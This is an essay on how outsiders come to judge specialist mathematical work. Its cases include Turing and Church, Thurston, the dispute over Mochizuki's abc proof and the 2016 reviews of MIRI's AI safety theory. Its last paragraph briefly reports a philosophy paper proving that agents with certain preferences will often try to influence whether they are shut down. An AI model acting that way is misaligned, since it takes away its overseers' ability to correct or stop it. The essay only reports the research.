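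Judges also influence one another. *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* reports that mathematicians' judgements of beauty tend to conform to other people's judgements. If fifty people praise a theorem after hearing a famous colleague praise it, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had judged it separately.

The organizers of the 2014 NeurIPS experiment checked the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores were unrelated to later citations. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Reviewers could apparently recognize weak papers but couldn't predict which good ones would be cited most. The ESA committees had similarly agreed only about the weakest papers.

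A commenter on Lee's post thought that STOC or FOCS should have published a 1999 paper by Elias Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, which appeared at a less prestigious conference. The paper is about how much worse a network performs when each user picks the route that suits them best than when somebody plans all the routes, which researchers now call the price of anarchy. The commenter thought the paper not very interesting technically, and didn't say whether it had been submitted to STOC or FOCS. In 2012 Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou shared the Gödel Prize, a leading award for theoretical computer science papers. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had shared the first one in 1993. When each prize was awarded, other researchers had been building on the paper for years, so the prize committee, like those that give Test of Time awards, could see what had come of it.

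## How results were recognized in young and small fields

Theoretical computer science has enough researchers that a second committee can correct the first one's mistake. In a young or isolated field, the only people able to judge a result may be its author's students and friends, and everyone else has to decide whether to trust them. Outsiders came to accept some results first judged this way, but Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has divided a small group from most other number theorists since 2012.

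### What counts as a calculation

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of a standard logical language is valid. Anyone who found such a procedure could write it down, but proving that none exists required an exact definition of a procedure, which nobody had.

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, was then developing a notation for functions, the lambda calculus, with his students Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser. Around 1934 he proposed that people can calculate a function on the whole numbers exactly when they can define it in this notation. Kleene later recalled that he immediately tried to refute the proposal, failed, and became a supporter overnight. He had tried Cantor's method, which meant listing the definable functions and describing a new one that differs from the nth function at n. Anyone could seemingly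 calculate the new function, though it would not be on the list. But some expressions in the notation lead to calculations that never end, and Kleene saw that no procedure could remove exactly those from the list, so nobody could calculate the new function.

Gödel was visiting Princeton, and Church reported in a letter that Gödel found the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel lectured that year on a different definition, which used systems of equations and built on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. Church and Kleene proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions, and Church used them to show that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist. Gödel still had doubts, even about his own definition. This was reasonable, because the people behind the two definitions worked in the same building and talked to each other, so they could easily have overlooked the same thing.

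Alan Turing was a 23-year-old at Cambridge who had not heard of Church's work. In 1936 he began from what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper:

1. The person writes symbols in squares, and a single long strip of squares is enough.
2. There are only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look almost identical.
3. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and has only finitely many states of mind, for much the same reason.
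4. The next step depends only on the state of mind and the symbols in view. The person may change a symbol, look at a square a limited distance away, or enter a new state.

A machine with a finite table of instructions can do all of this, so it can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules. Turing proved that no such machine answers Hilbert's question. When he learned of Church's work, he added a proof that his machines calculate the same functions as Church's lambda calculus. Emil Post, in New York, published a very similar description of a calculating worker the same year.

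Turing's analysis persuaded Gödel within a few years, and Church conceded in a review that Turing's definition had the advantage of being obviously right. The equivalence proofs had shown that the different definitions picked out the same functions, but Gödel, the most sceptical judge, wanted a reason to think the definition was correct. Turing gave one that anybody who had done long division could examine. Fewer than ten people had done nearly all of this work. Mathematicians outside logic had more reason to take notice in 1947, when Post and Andrei Markov separately proved that no procedure can solve a problem about strings of symbols that Axel Thue had posed in 1914.

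### Thurston empties one field and fills another

A foliation divides a space into thin layers that fit together smoothly. Parallel stripes can cover the surface of a doughnut, but not the surface of a sphere, where the circles of latitude, for example, shrink to points at the poles. A number called the Euler characteristic explains the difference. It is 0 for the doughnut and 2 for the sphere. Manifolds are spaces of any dimension that look like ordinary space close up. One of the field's main conjectures was that every closed manifold (one that is finite and has no edge) with Euler characteristic 0 has a foliation whose layers are one dimension lower than the manifold. Thurston published a proof in 1976.

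*W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics* (Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, 2019) describes France as the world centre of research on foliations when Thurston entered the field, with an active group at Orsay. In 1971 French mathematicians had just found a number associated with certain foliations, and nobody knew whether it was ever nonzero. Robert Roussarie quickly found an example where it was, and Thurston, still a graduate student, then proved that it can take any real value. John Milnor, one of the world's leading topologists, replied to the preprint with a five-page letter. Within four or five years Thurston had solved all the major open problems on foliations.

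Specialists could check Thurston's results on foliations and recognized them almost at once. In 1976 the American Mathematical Society gave him a major prize for them. But the Orsay group disappeared and the field stagnated. Thurston recalled that mathematicians were advising one another not to go into foliations because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

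Thurston partly blamed his papers, which assumed background that only insiders had, so graduate students found the proofs too hard to learn. He also blamed his assumption that people wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and prove their own theorems. He didn't think a lack of good questions was to blame, and his 1976 paper had called for further work because the foliations his method produced were hard to picture.

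He behaved differently with his next subject, the shapes of three-dimensional manifolds. In the mid-1970s he conjectured that every such manifold can be cut, in a standard way, into pieces that each have one of eight kinds of geometry. This geometrization conjecture includes the Poincaré conjecture as a special case. He soon proved geometrization for a large class, the Haken manifolds, which contain surfaces that are useful to cut along. The most important of the eight geometries is hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Most topologists considered hyperbolic geometry an obscure side branch, and it took them a while to see what the conjecture meant or why it was relevant.

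Thurston began writing notes for a graduate course and sending them out every couple of months, eventually to about 1,200 people. Seminars formed around the world to read them. They usually replied that the notes were inspiring, but that they had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. At a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, but would have needed an hour to explain them to analysts. For other parts the reverse was true, and many parts would have taken at least an hour to explain to anyone there, because nobody had the background.

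William Thurston concentrated on teaching people how to think about 3-manifolds and was slow to publish proofs of the theorems he knew how to prove. When he published substantial parts of his proof of the geometrization conjecture for Haken manifolds, he got almost no feedback. Others found their own proofs, and some of the concepts they developed became interesting in themselves. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book-length account of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2007. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a Lean version of that account, and another group has announced its own.

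The comparison is unusually informative because the same person did both pieces of work, so talent can't explain the difference. But by 1980 Thurston was famous, and topologists had wanted to settle the Poincaré conjecture for most of a century. The account of why people left also comes mostly from Thurston. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos quote it and add a simpler explanation, that he had solved the problems the Orsay group was working on. On either explanation, solving a field's open problems can earn the solver immediate recognition and leave fewer people in the field to build on the result.

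### Jaffe and Quinn on speculation

Mathematicians accepted and used Thurston's theorem on Haken manifolds well before a full written proof was available. They relied on the written parts, their experience of him, and the opinions of experts to whom he had explained the rest. In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn criticized this practice in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, writing that for many investigators Thurston's "unredeemed claim became a roadblock rather than an inspiration" (quoted in Harriss and Stange, *Mathematical Illustration*, 2026).

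Jaffe and Quinn were mainly concerned with physicists, who were then producing much new mathematics by methods that nobody could make rigorous. They called such work "theoretical mathematics", by analogy with theoretical physics, and wanted to encourage it. But they proposed that authors present unproved statements as conjectures, that a large share of the credit go to whoever eventually supplies the proof, and that journals stop publishing announcements of results whose proofs nobody had written up.

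Their warning example was the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which studied curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. They said that it collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation, and that in 1946 André Weil still felt he had to defend his interest in the subject. But much of what the Italians had claimed was right. Federigo Enriques's classification of surfaces, from before the First World War, was correct, but outsiders had no proof they could rely on until Kunihiko Kodaira proved and extended it with modern methods in the 1960s.

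The physicists had a much faster success with a problem from geometry. Geometers wanted to count certain curves on a quintic threefold, a three-dimensional shape defined by an equation of degree five. They had known since the nineteenth century that a typical one contains 2,875 straight lines, and Sheldon Katz counted its 609,250 conics in 1986. In 1991 Philip Candelas and three colleagues used mirror symmetry, an idea from string theory, to predict the numbers for every degree. For degree three they predicted 317,206,375 curves, but two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had calculated a different number by computer. Ellingsrud and Strømme then found a mistake in their program, and the corrected result matched the prediction. Proofs of the predictions followed about five years later.

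The physicists' method was foreign to most geometers, but its answer was a whole number, which is easy to compare with another. A wrong method was very unlikely to produce the right nine digits by chance, so the agreement gave geometers a strong reason to learn about mirror symmetry before anyone could prove it.

Before the Jaffe–Quinn article appeared, the *Bulletin*'s editor, Richard Palais, sent it to people it named and to others he knew had strong views. In *Editor's Column*, Palais warned readers not to treat the replies as a referendum. Michael Atiyah thought suppressing speculation would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". Saunders Mac Lane worried that Jaffe and Quinn had conceded too much to speculation. Thom, the inventor of catastrophe theory, said the word "rigor" reminded him of rigor mortis. One contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* objected that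 theoretical mathematics already existed under the name of applied mathematics. Thurston's essay on proof and progress was also a reply.

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, pointed out that few of those who replied had suffered from the problem. A powerful mathematician at a major centre can tell good new work from bad and ask the author about the gaps. Everyone else depends on the literature, including later generations, who can't ask anyone. They compared mathematics to a tree in which only the leaves and a thin outer layer are alive, while the dead wood underneath holds it up. They argued that mathematicians should therefore make sure a result is sound before it becomes part of the literature that supports later work.

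Jaffe and Quinn also answered Thurston's example of Wiles, whose proof the experts had believed before checking the details. By December 1993 the details had turned out to be inconclusive, which they took to show that the written proof comes first. They were right that the theorem was still in doubt, since Wiles and Taylor did not repair the proof until the following year.

Neither side had evidence about how often speculation helps or harms a field, and they were partly talking about different people. Thurston's letters, lectures and unpolished notes worked for people who could join a seminar or write to him. An outsider who wants to use a theorem needs a published proof, or at least a prediction to test. Nearly everyone is an outsider to a small field, and its few insiders may not be around for long.

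### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a + b = c that share no factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For example, in 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210. But d is sometimes much smaller than c. In 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343, the middle number is 3¹⁰ × 109 and the last is 23⁵, so d is only 2 × 3 × 23 × 109 = 15,042, and c is larger than d to the power 1.6. The conjecture says that for any power above 1, only finitely many such sums have c larger than d to that power.

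Nobody doubts that a proof would matter, because so much would follow from it. Suppose c were always less than d², a stronger statement that many number theorists also believe. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ had a solution with no common factor, d would be at most abc, which is less than c³. Then cⁿ would be less than c⁶, so n would be less than 6. This short argument would prove Fermat's Last Theorem for all exponents except 3, 4 and 5, which mathematicians settled long ago.

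In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto, released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They used his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which had a large vocabulary that nobody else knew. Three months later, in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, Cathy O'Neil (2012) argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the job of the person who claims it. She thought it would be kind of other mathematicians to try to understand Mochizuki's proof, but that it wasn't their responsibility.

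Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, explains the idea with a simplified model. Raising numbers to the Nth power respects multiplication, since (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition, since (1 + 1)² is 4 and 1² + 1² is 2. Take two copies of a number system and match each number in one with its Nth power in the other. The logarithm of a number's size is then N times as large on one side as on the other. IUT is supposed to show that the two logarithms nevertheless agree up to a small error. If they do, they can't be very large. For instance, if 3h exceeds h by at most 10, then h is at most 5. A limit of this kind for elliptic curves would imply the abc conjecture.

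A few colleagues studied the theory and said they understood it. Workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford did little to spread that understanding. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit described the difficulty in a 2017 blog post, *Latest on abc*. The crucial inequality, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, comes from a theorem whose statement takes more than five pages and whose proof is essentially that it follows from the definitions. A reader has to get through nearly 500 pages to reach that point.

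In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading German number theorists, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that the step to Corollary 3.12 fails. In their view, if one keeps consistent track of how the copies correspond, the permitted error becomes as large as the N-fold difference, and the inequality gives no information. Mochizuki replied that they had treated as identical objects that his theory must keep distinct.

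A journal published by RIMS accepted the papers in 2020 and printed them in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor, which did little to reassure doubters. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had spent years trying to verify the proof, said in 2020 that opinion had hardly changed since 2018, according to a later post also called *Latest on abc*. In 2023 the Japanese businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in the theory.

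Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025). He says Mochizuki's argument needs many distinct versions of arithmetic, which Mochizuki's papers don't provide but Joshi's own broader theory does. Mochizuki dismissed Joshi's papers as having no meaningful mathematical content. Scholze, who disagrees with Mochizuki on most of this dispute, also found a problem in them (*A Report From Mochizuki*).

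The most careful independent examination so far comes from Project LANA (2026), a group that is trying to translate the disputed argument into Lean. Its core members include Kedlaya, Hoshi and two experts in formal proof, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, so both the sceptics and Mochizuki's circle are represented. After a year and a half of meetings, the group had reduced the disagreement to whether two constructions that Mochizuki uses to calculate the same quantity match as they have to. LANA could not reconstruct a proof that they do. Part of Mochizuki's explanation is that certain objects are "linked", but LANA points out that any two objects of this kind are linked in the plain sense, so the word needs a more exact meaning.

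The interim report of July 2026 leaves open whether this is a real gap or something the group has failed to understand. LANA believes that the abc conjecture will follow if somebody fills the gap. The group describes its position as close to Scholze and Stix's criticism but different in several respects. Woit wrote in *Various and Sundry* that the gap is exactly where Scholze and Stix said it was.

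Mochizuki is writing his own Lean code. In April 2026 he described it as skeletal and early in the first of five planned stages. He considers the logic simple and values Lean mostly as a way to communicate. He thinks people won't study the theory until they are confident it is right, and can't become confident until they have studied it. He argues that Lean could break this circle because whether a proof passes its checks doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most experts regard the conjecture as open and that hardly any will discuss the matter publicly. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto, is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring people together on the surrounding mathematics.

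When someone supplies a complete argument, Lean can already do what Mochizuki hopes for. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. No human could read it. The next day the non-profit organization that develops Lean said that it had run the code and had full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But Lean can check a proof only if every step is written out, and so far nobody has been able to write down the disputed step in IUT in enough detail.

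### Different work at different stages

Church's group, Thurston and Mochizuki's critics worked in fields at very different stages, and Tao thinks the standard for good work should depend on the stage. In a mature field, people know which methods tend to succeed, so he thinks it makes sense to build general theories rigorously and spend most time and money on proven approaches. In a newer field, he gives more weight to conjecture, experiment and analogy. He would still have a few independent people explore unlikely ideas in any field.

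Tao's advice fits the successes fairly well. In 1934, logic most needed a convincing definition of computability, and Turing's argument for his definition appealed to experience and could not be proved in any formal system. Thurston's conjecture gave topologists a goal, and computer calculations supported it in many cases long before Perelman's proof. Mirror symmetry began as an analogy from physics. But the Italian geometers also relied on intuition in a young subject, and their successors had to sort the true claims from the false ones. The advice is therefore safest when combined with Jaffe and Quinn's rule that authors should label conjectures as conjectures.

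Tao also says that outside observers should take part in debates about what a field needs, because insiders can agree on a direction without noticing that it is unbalanced. Outsiders can contribute to these debates only if they can tell what the insiders have achieved.

### What outsiders could do without joining

In each case where outsiders came to accept the work, they could state, check or use some part of it without learning the whole theory. A Turing machine is easy to describe, and Post and Markov used the idea to settle a question unrelated to Church's notation. Geometers could compare a physicist's number with their own. Topologists who didn't understand Thurston's proof could still prove theorems that assumed a manifold splits into geometric pieces, as Thurston recommended. His foliation theorems were also easy to state, which helps explain why they won a prize so soon. Accessible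 results like these were enough for recognition, but a field also needed readable explanations and unsolved problems to keep people working in it.

Inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) has not given outsiders a surprising number that they could calculate separately, as mirror symmetry did. The abc conjecture, which IUT is meant to prove, is easy to state, but checking its predictions wouldn't help, since most number theorists already expect them to be true. In 2022 Mochizuki and four colleagues published a version of IUT with explicit estimates and used it to derive Fermat's Last Theorem for large exponents. This is much weaker evidence than a surprising number would be, because Wiles had already proved the theorem and the derivation depends on the disputed corollary.

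Four cases can't establish a rule, and these four are a poor sample because they are famous. Gödel, Turing and Thurston were exceptional, and Princeton and Cambridge were good places from which to attract attention. The abc dispute is also about whether a proof is correct, whereas Thurston's difficulty was getting people to see why his work mattered. Measuring how well usability by outsiders predicts recognition would require knowing how many usable results were ignored, and those mostly come from fields that nobody wrote histories of.

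We know about one forgotten result because its author was Emil Post. By 1921 he had found an argument that some problems have no solution procedure, and saw that it led to a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, ten years before Gödel published his. Post didn't publish the argument because he felt it would be incomplete until he had analysed every possible way of calculating. A journal rejected the account he wrote in 1941. It appeared in full in 1965, eleven years after his death, when logicians already had Gödel's and Turing's versions and could see what he had done.

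## What outside experts said about agent foundations results

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, asked outside experts to review results from agent foundations. It was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate because few people had the right background. Nobody seems to have carried out a fuller review since.

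### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more new staff. Of the twelve reviewers it recruited, four were its own technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The other eight, whom it did not name, were seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

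The external reviewers judged how new each result was, whether the argument held up, how long somebody else would need to derive it, and how much it helped explain good reasoning by someone who can't work out every consequence of what they know. The advisers judged whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other safety research. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's programme on risks from AI, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

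Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five of them external. The most favorable were for *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which concerns programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will later do the same, so the old version has to reason about another program that checks proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the old version can't simply prove that its own proof system is reliable.

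Fallenstein and Kumar arranged the proof systems in levels. Each level assumes one more "inaccessible cardinal", an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. Anything provable from n of these infinities is true if n + 1 of them exist. A program that assumes ten can therefore approve a successor that assumes nine, and so on down. They wrote software that produces the necessary proofs automatically in HOL, a logic that several proof-checking programs use.

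The external reviewer called the results an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program. One adviser thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb, not proofs. Another adviser also doubted that practical systems would face the obstacle, but considered the paper about as promising as other proposals for safety research.

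The other two papers came from work on uncertainty about mathematics. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs longer. The probability of each statement converges, as do the probabilities along suitable lists in which each statement implies the next. One external reviewer saw no reason to care about such lists. The reviewer also objected that the procedure's running time is double exponential, which for an input of 10 means something like 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with more than 300 digits. Someone who stopped the procedure early would probably be unable to tell how close its answer was to the final one.

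The second external reviewer was not very impressed either, but thought others might be, and wanted to see a natural case in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones did not. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the paper needed such a case and supplied one. Ordinary arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of one kind, and some earlier methods treated the truth of each as independent of the others. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of being true, the probability that a thousand of them were all true would be about 1 in 23,000, and the probability that all of them were true would be zero. Those methods therefore rule out ordinary arithmetic from the start, and the new one does not. The running time did not trouble Soares, because no computer can carry out the existing theories of ideal prediction, and he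 counted any computable method as progress.

The reviewers were most critical of *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor. The paper studies a forecaster who predicts the results of computations with the help of several advisers, but learns those results after longer and longer delays. If the result of computation n is delayed by 2ⁿ steps, only 19 results have arrived after a million steps, so no forecaster can always match the best adviser. Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore assumed that one adviser makes the best possible predictions from the available information, and proved that the forecaster's predictions eventually become as good as that adviser's.

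The standard method for weighing advisers' predictions gives more weight to advisers who have done well. In the paper's example, one coin toss decides a long run of results. If it comes up heads, an adviser who always predicts heads seems to have been right many times, although there was only one toss, and the standard method gives that adviser too much weight. One external reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the result in a couple of weeks and write up a correct proof in another month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The first found errors in the proof of a key lemma but suspected that it could be repaired, and Taylor later published clarifications. Soares agreed with nearly all of the second review, including that the algorithm was easy to find, but thought the result was less trivial than the first reviewer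 had recognized.

Soares didn't find either paper compelling on its own. He cared about how they fitted together, because the simplest way to respect logical relations between statements conflicted with the simplest way to learn statistical patterns. The search for a way around this conflict led to logical induction. It was the fifth result in the review, but it was not yet written up, and MIRI had asked the foundation to keep it confidential. No external reviewer saw it, so the field's best-known theorem received the least outside scrutiny. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews, which the foundation did not publish.

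### Two verdicts and a grant

Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. The remaining paper, Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors*, received very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

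The foundation was less sure of its verdict on safety. Its advisers mostly doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial, though some thought it could help. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and the leading AI systems of 2026 all come from deep learning, so this objection is stronger now.

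Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research. It said its judgement was uncertain because hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess the work. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The foundation made the grant for reasons other than the theorems. It valued MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right goals, wanted a variety of approaches to safety, and hoped for better results from a newer programme on machine learning. It also thought MIRI deserved something for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

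### MIRI's predictions

Before the reviews began, Soares sent the foundation his own estimates of how likely external reviewers were to call each paper "good" rather than "bad", "meh" or "I don't know what this is". He warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the estimates.

| Paper | Soares's chance of "good" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth solution | 40 per cent or more | Not reviewed |
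| *Optimal Predictors* | 25 per cent | Very mixed reviews |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20 per cent | Neither external reviewer impressed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10 per cent | External reviewer impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8 per cent | Neither external reviewer impressed |

Soares was right to expect little for the two papers about uncertainty, but he gave low odds to the paper that did best. He said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer reported several. He did correctly predict that reviewers would complain that *Asymptotic Convergence* neglected standard simplifications from its field.

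MIRI had also predicted that, without much more discussion than they had time for, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the reviews are very weak evidence about progress. Yudkowsky gave a reason in an email that Soares published with his reply. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, which anyone who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think they could have found too. The theorists who complained in 2008 that conference committees undervalued simple ideas had made a similar point. But people also feel they could have thought of a trivial result. What others later do with a simple idea usually shows whether it was important or trivial, and in 2016 it was too early for that.

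Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI, wrote that its explanation made it sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group. He thought the review had given MIRI an unusually fair hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. Soares accepted some of the blame for Dewey's doubts. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares found that Dewey hadn't understood many of the ideas Soares thought he had explained.

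MIRI's staff also pointed out that the foundation had left out their solution to the grain of truth problem, the only paper they submitted that was aimed at academic readers, because it didn't meet other criteria. This is a fair complaint about the verdict on the mathematics, since reviewers could have seen at once that the paper answered a question from outside the field, and Soares expected them to like it more than the other submissions. Including it would probably not have changed the advisers' view of how useful the agenda was for safety, which didn't depend on how hard the theorems were.

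Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He knew the mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, and thought that only some of the most talented might produce as much. He also thought that much of MIRI's achievement was in stating problems precisely, after which the solutions were sometimes easy. A reader of his post had taken the comparison to be about the number of papers. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had definitely not counted papers, and quoted passages in which they asked whether the definitions suited the problem. The reviewer who saw no point in lists of statements, for instance, was criticizing a definition. Steinhardt added that nobody can judge a definition apart from the theory that can be built on it. By that standard, the reviewers judged *Inductive Coherence* too early to say much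 in its favour, just before logical induction replaced its definition with a better one.

### Dewey's assessment and the 2017 grant

MIRI divides research on aligning AI with human interests into three kinds: theory for building and understanding reliable systems, better ways of specifying what people value, and ways to limit the harm from imperfect systems. The 2016 review covered only the first. Dewey published his own assessment of that part in 2017. He estimated about a 20 per cent chance that the theory would significantly help researchers build safe advanced AI if it matured and people did little other research on alignment. He then halved this figure because he thought it looked better to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, the theory would have little to add.

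Dewey had two main reasons for doubt. He had never found a case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The closest example he considered was AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, but he could say only that two accomplished machine learning researchers had found it inspiring. The theory of ideal reasoning also had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He didn't think MIRI's unusual style fully explained this, because other topics MIRI had proposed, such as designing systems that accept correction, had attracted university researchers.

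But Dewey noticed that the same argument would count against MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a very significant step forward for philosophy. For that view he relied on the few philosophers he knew who had seriously evaluated it, and he blamed social barriers for its lack of wider support. He had no comparable outside experts to vouch for the rest of the theory. He still wanted someone to fund it at roughly its existing size, because almost nobody else would and because more AI researchers might come to support it.

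Soares replied that he expected a good theory of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure at once, just as probability theory helps people understand machine learning methods that only approximate it. He compared early mistakes in AI design to a small 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which has caused security holes ever since.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier amount per year. The main new reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed researcher with an outstanding reputation in machine learning and an interest in AI safety. The foundation had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would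 look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, but it was now more confident that the work might turn out to be extremely valuable. Lewis had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 that the foundation's next evaluation would not be more favourable, and he paid Shulman after this one.

One anonymous opinion is weak evidence, especially after a dozen less enthusiastic ones. If each expert had a one in ten chance of loving a mediocre result, a funder who asked thirteen would have about a three in four chance of finding at least one who loved it. But the thirteenth reviewer was judging a different and much stronger result, which none of the external reviewers in 2016 had seen. The opinion is better evidence about the mathematics than about its value for safety, and the foundation's own advisers were still mostly unconvinced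 of that value.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published another technical review of MIRI's theorems. MIRI has largely moved on from the work the experts reviewed. MIRI (2025) describes two teams, one for communications and one for governance, that are trying to stop the race to build superintelligence.

### Journals and conferences

Referees decide whether a paper is new, sound and interesting enough for a particular set of readers, most of whom have no special interest in AI safety. That is a narrower question than the one Open Philanthropy asked.

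The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* expects its referees to check proofs closely, so its acceptance of Critch's version of Löb's theorem is good evidence that the theorem is correct and new to logicians. A conference on interactive theorem proving published the HOL paper in 2015, and specialists there could judge both the logic and the software. Acceptance by a conference that prints short papers is weaker evidence. The first paper on reflective oracles filled only five pages in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on logic and rational interaction, so referees could judge whether the idea was interesting but could hardly have checked a full proof. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which accepted the solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016, prints longer papers, but its referees are AI researchers, so their approval doesn't show that game theorists consider the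 problem solved.

Logical induction has had little formal scrutiny. In 2017 the conference Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge accepted a short account by its inventors. Economists, logicians, philosophers and computer scientists all attend, so the conference has suitable judges for work that mixes their fields. In 2023 it also accepted the theory of bounded inductive rationality by Oesterheld and his colleagues. But the full paper on logical induction runs to more than a hundred pages and seems never to have appeared in a journal, so it is unclear whether any referee has checked all its proofs.

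Philosophy journals have accepted some of MIRI's work on decision theory and rejected some. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective in its field, published *Cheating Death in Damascus* by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares. In the paper's example, Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for you there. You can stay in Damascus or pay to flee to Aleppo. Under the standard theory, which considers only what your action causes, you can never settle on a choice, because the other city always looks safer than the one you lean towards. Levinstein and Soares argue that Death's prediction depends on the same reasoning as your choice, so Death will be wherever you go, and you may as well stay in Damascus and save the fare.

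The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a related paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for another journal, which rejected it, and he made his report public in 2018. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, misdescribed its place in the existing literature, and didn't support its main claims with coherent arguments. A philosophy journal's acceptance means that an argument is worth answering, and referees often recommend papers whose conclusions they reject. In 2024 *Philosophical Studies* published Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, which proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether anyone presses their off switch. The paper is about safety, but the referees had to judge only the theorems and the philosophy.

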